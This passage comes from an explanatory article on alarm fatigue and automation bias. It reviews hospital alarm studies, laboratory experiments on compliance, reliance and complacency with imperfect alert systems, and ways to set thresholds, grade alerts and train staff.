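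In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues report similar evidence from 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and less severe alarms about patients' vital signs in a median of 132 seconds. When there were 100 more alarms an hour, staff took less than one second longer to confirm the most severe alarms, but about 21 seconds longer to confirm the less severe ones. Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button, so these times do not show how quickly they treated the patient.

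Interviews with 20 of the staff suggest another reason for missed alarms. Almost all thought the whole team was responsible for responding. One doctor said that when the nurse was away, others might not react because they assumed the alarm was someone else's problem. Naming one person to respond would deal with this even if the number of alarms stayed the same.

The evidence that nurses slow down after a burst of useless alarms is mixed, but there is stronger evidence that they judge each alarm by its context. Nurses interviewed for *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) relied on context, and judged that only 7% of the alarm responses observed needed any treatment. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue, as *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes, so a study based on response times and one based on how tired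 nurses feel may measure different things.

### Crying wolf in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of differing patients, because researchers decide who gets the false alerts. The psychologist Breznitz warned volunteers in stages that they would receive an electric shock. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most of those who did so acted right after the first warning. Breznitz found that a false alarm made people less afraid the next time they were warned. He called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect.

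In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people responded to alarms while working on another task. About 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. If half the alarms were true, they responded to about half. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

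Matching seems reasonable but is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 75% of alarms are true, the participant cannot tell which, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. Responding to every alarm is right 75% of the time. Responding to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time:

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Matching would do far more harm if real problems were rarer. If 10% of alerts were true and staff answered a random 10% of them, they would miss 90% of the real problems that the system had found. The filmed nurses did much better because they knew the patient, could see the type of alarm and often had a good idea of its cause, so their choices were not random. If an alert gives staff less information, such as only a risk score, they may behave more like the people in the laboratory.

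### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguished two ways of trusting an alert system. Compliance means acting on its alerts, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. In theory, false alerts should reduce only compliance, because they make alerts less believable, and missed problems should reduce only reliance, because they make silence less believable.

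Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, and this failure occurred in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid. A second group had an aid that spoke an alert at every failure and gave no false alerts. The third group's aid also detected all 40 failures but gave 32 false alerts, so its precision was 56%. The fourth group's aid gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

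| Aid | Time to report a failure after a true alert | Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alerts | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

The students whose aid gave false alerts were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. They still reported 93% of the failures it alerted them to, but apparently only after checking the gauge. Students whose aid missed some failures responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance.

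Students who had received false alerts did worse at the joystick task even while the aid was silent. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with about 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. False alerts had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance, which was surprising because an aid that never misses a failure lets people ignore the gauge until it gives an alert. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), an earlier eye-tracking study of people flying simulated drones, also found that frequent false alerts drew attention towards the gauges and away from other tasks.

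The experiment was small, with eight students in each group, and its conditions were extreme. Both faulty aids were wrong in 40% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect. Those with the miss-prone aid overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed, because they were largely doing the job themselves. People may behave differently with an aid that misses one failure a year.

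Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, tested more realistic aids that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained one. Before each image, a red cue warned of a target or a green cue indicated that there was none. The researchers measured how ready students were to report a target with a number called c:

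c = −½ × [z(share of targets reported) + z(share of empty images reported as targets)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a lower c means that someone is readier to report a target. Compliance is how far c falls after a red cue, and reliance is how far it rises after a green one, both compared with trials without cues. For example, a student who, without a cue, reports a target in 80% of the images that contain one and 20% of those that don't has a c of 0. If those figures rise to 95% and 50% after a red cue, c falls to −0.82, so compliance is 0.82.

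Students complied with red cues about as much when 75% of green cues were correct as when 95% were. But when 90% of green cues were correct, students relied on them if 95% of red cues were correct and not at all if only 75% were. A hospital whose alerts are often false may therefore lose one of the main benefits of an alert system, which is that staff can spend less time checking patients without alerts.

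The students would also have done better by simply obeying the cues. The cues alone had a d′ of 1.93 in the less accurate conditions and 3.03 in the more accurate ones, while students who had both the cues and the images averaged at most 1.64 and 2.39.

Some evidence suggests that false alerts are not always worse than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* found that miss-prone systems harmed performance, while an aid with four false alerts for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. This need not contradict the earlier experiments, because the ratio of false alerts to misses does not determine what share of alerts are true. An aid that catches 95 of 100 problems, misses five and gives 20 false alerts also has a four-to-one ratio, but 83% of its alerts are true.

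### When is an aid worse than none?

In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and plotted how much each aid had helped or harmed performance against its reliability. Aids tended to harm performance when their reliability was below about 70% and to improve it when their reliability was higher. Reliability mattered more when people were busy, probably because they could not spare the time to check the aid.

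Many medical alerts are right a quarter of the time or less, so they may seem to fall well below this limit. But reliability is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including its silences, whereas precision covers only its alerts. The two figures are often similar in laboratories, where about half the trials contain a problem. They can be far apart in a hospital. Using the figures for Epic's second sepsis model at Emory, where 25% of alerts were true:

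reliability = 0.035 × 0.60 + 0.965 × 0.94 = 93%

This does not prove that the model is useful either, because a system that never raised an alert would have a reliability of 96.5%. The 70% estimate is a reasonable warning about aids for tasks like those in the laboratory, but it does not set a minimum precision for hospitals.

Ward staff can also do less without help than the people in these experiments. Dixon's students could see the gauge the whole time and did well with no aid, so a poor aid could only distract them. A nurse cannot watch every patient, so an imprecise alert may prompt a useful visit that would not otherwise have happened. The Saudi sepsis trial suggests that such visits can be worthwhile, but only if staff do the twentieth check as carefully as the first, which alert fatigue makes doubtful.

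### Trusting the machine too much

People can also respond badly to a system that is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers noticed 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. In a second experiment, volunteers who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all the failures.

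The second result suggests that people overlook failures partly because they have other things to do. If a system rarely fails, attending to another task is often a good use of time and may look foolish only after a failure. For this reason, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write of "apparent over-reliance" in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*. An operator who misses a problem when no alert sounds may have assumed that silence meant nothing was wrong, or may have checked the screen and misread it. Telling operators to trust the system less would help only with the first kind of mistake.

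Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, distinguished errors of omission, where people fail to respond to a problem because the system gave no alert, from errors of commission, where they follow the system's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Students in a simple flight simulator responded to 97% of certain events without an aid, but to only 59% with an aid that failed to announce those events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it and they had been told the instruments were always right.

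The participants were students, not trained operators, and they had nothing at stake beyond the experiment. But the omission result is a reason for caution when adding alerts to a job that people already do well. They may start to miss problems they used to find, even if the alerts help them find others.

### Rare problems are easier to overlook

A person can also miss a problem while looking straight at it, especially if such problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen, a task similar to screening luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, but 30% when only one screen in 100 did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to answer more readily that nothing is there.

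This makes human review a weaker safeguard than it seems. In the earlier example of a security centre, an analyst who rechecked 100 closed alerts a day would come across a real attack about once every 257 days. If the analyst overlooked 30% of these attacks, the average time between discoveries would rise to about a year. The true miss rate could be higher or lower, because reading logs differs from searching a picture and attacks would be far rarer than the tools in Wolfe's study.

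Alerts can help with this problem by raising the share of real cases among those people review. If a system selects 100 cases and 20 are real, each reviewer finds a real one regularly. But this helps only with the cases the system selects, and reviewers may search the rest less carefully.

### Setting a threshold for the machine and the person together

Engineers often choose a threshold by treating the machine as if it worked alone. The standard rule is to raise an alert when the evidence is strong enough that

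probability of the data if there is a problem / probability of the data if there is none > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alert / cost of a miss]

Here p is the base rate. If 1% of cases are real problems and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alert, the right-hand side is 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. So the machine should alert whenever the data fit a problem at least about as well as they fit normal operation.

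Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argued that when a person has to check the alerts, the best threshold for the machine alone may be a poor one for the two together. The person is a second detector with limited time and attention, and the machine's threshold determines how many alerts they have to check.

Suppose a system checks 1,000 cases a day, and ten of them are real problems. One person has time to investigate 30 alerts properly. That person recognises every real problem they investigate, but cannot tell beforehand which alerts are true.

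| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's recall | 90% | 70% |
| False-alert rate | 10% | 2% |
| True alerts a day | 9 | 7 |
| False alerts a day | 99 | 20 |
| Real problems the machine flags | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Real problems the person finds | 2.5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

If the machine acted alone, the lower threshold would be better, with a total cost of 199 a day compared with 320 for the higher one, counting each miss as 100 and each false alert as 1. But a person checking the alerts finds nearly three times as many problems with the higher threshold, because they have time to investigate all 27 of its alerts.

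The best threshold would change if a second person joined the team, if the alerts came with enough information to dismiss most false ones at a glance, or if people began to miss things after a long quiet period. A hospital cannot find the best threshold from old patient records alone, because those records do not show how staff would have responded to a different number of alerts. The hospital has to try several thresholds with the people who will use them.

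People working with a machine aid can also perform well below what the combination makes possible. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared the performance of people using an accurate aid, with a d′ of 3, against several mathematical models of how a person's judgement and the aid's could be combined. The participants did almost as badly as the least efficient models predicted, mainly because they used the aid too little. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently.

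### Graded alerts

An ordinary alert looks the same for a borderline case as for an obvious one. A graded alert, sometimes called a likelihood alert, also shows how probable or serious the problem is. Suppose ten of 100 alerts are true. If the system marks 20 alerts as high-risk and eight of those are true, staff can investigate the 20 first and find eight of the ten real problems by checking a fifth of the alerts. The system could put the other 80, of which only two (2.5%) are true, on a list for later review.

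Hospital monitors already grade alarms by severity, and the filmed nurses and Swedish staff both responded much faster to the most severe ones. Grading works only if staff can believe the top grade. In the San Francisco study, alarms for a stopped heart had the highest grade, but 67% of them were false. Staff have to respond to these alarms however often they are wrong, so making better use of the monitor's seven channels would help more than adding another colour or sound.

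People may use a machine's advice poorly even when it shows how certain it is. In the benchmarking experiment, the aid gave an estimate of certainty with every judgement, but participants still made poor use of it. Grades may help more when they determine who receives an alert and how quickly that person must respond, because staff then do not have to decide what to do with a percentage.

### Explanations, feedback and practice failures

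An explanation could help people reject bad alerts, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with an AI aid did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference. The experiments covered many tasks besides alerts, so a well-designed explanation could still help in a particular job.

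Giving people evidence they can check quickly seems more promising than giving them a written argument. Screenshots persuaded the university's security analysts to use their AI companion more, but this does not show that they made fewer mistakes.

Feedback also helps less than might be expected. The students in Wiczorek's experiment learned after every trial whether they had been right, and still did worse than the cues alone. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) had more success with rare targets in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, using short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people received feedback. After this practice, volunteers missed fewer rare targets but gave more false alarms, because they had become more willing to report a target. That trade-off would be good in airport security, where someone can open the bag,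 but worse for a team that already has too many alerts to investigate.

Practice with a machine that fails can reduce over-reliance on it. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, but even they did not check everything they should have.

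A 2025 trial suggests that general training in AI does not remove the risk either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training and knew that the model could be wrong. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

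Organisations could also stage test cases that the system misses or gets wrong, much like a security centre's test attacks. This would give staff a recent reason to keep checking. The tests have to be rare enough not to take time from real problems, and staff need to learn immediately afterwards that it was a test. On a hospital ward, a simulated patient record would be safer than a false alarm at a real bedside, which would add to the alarms nurses already have to sort through.
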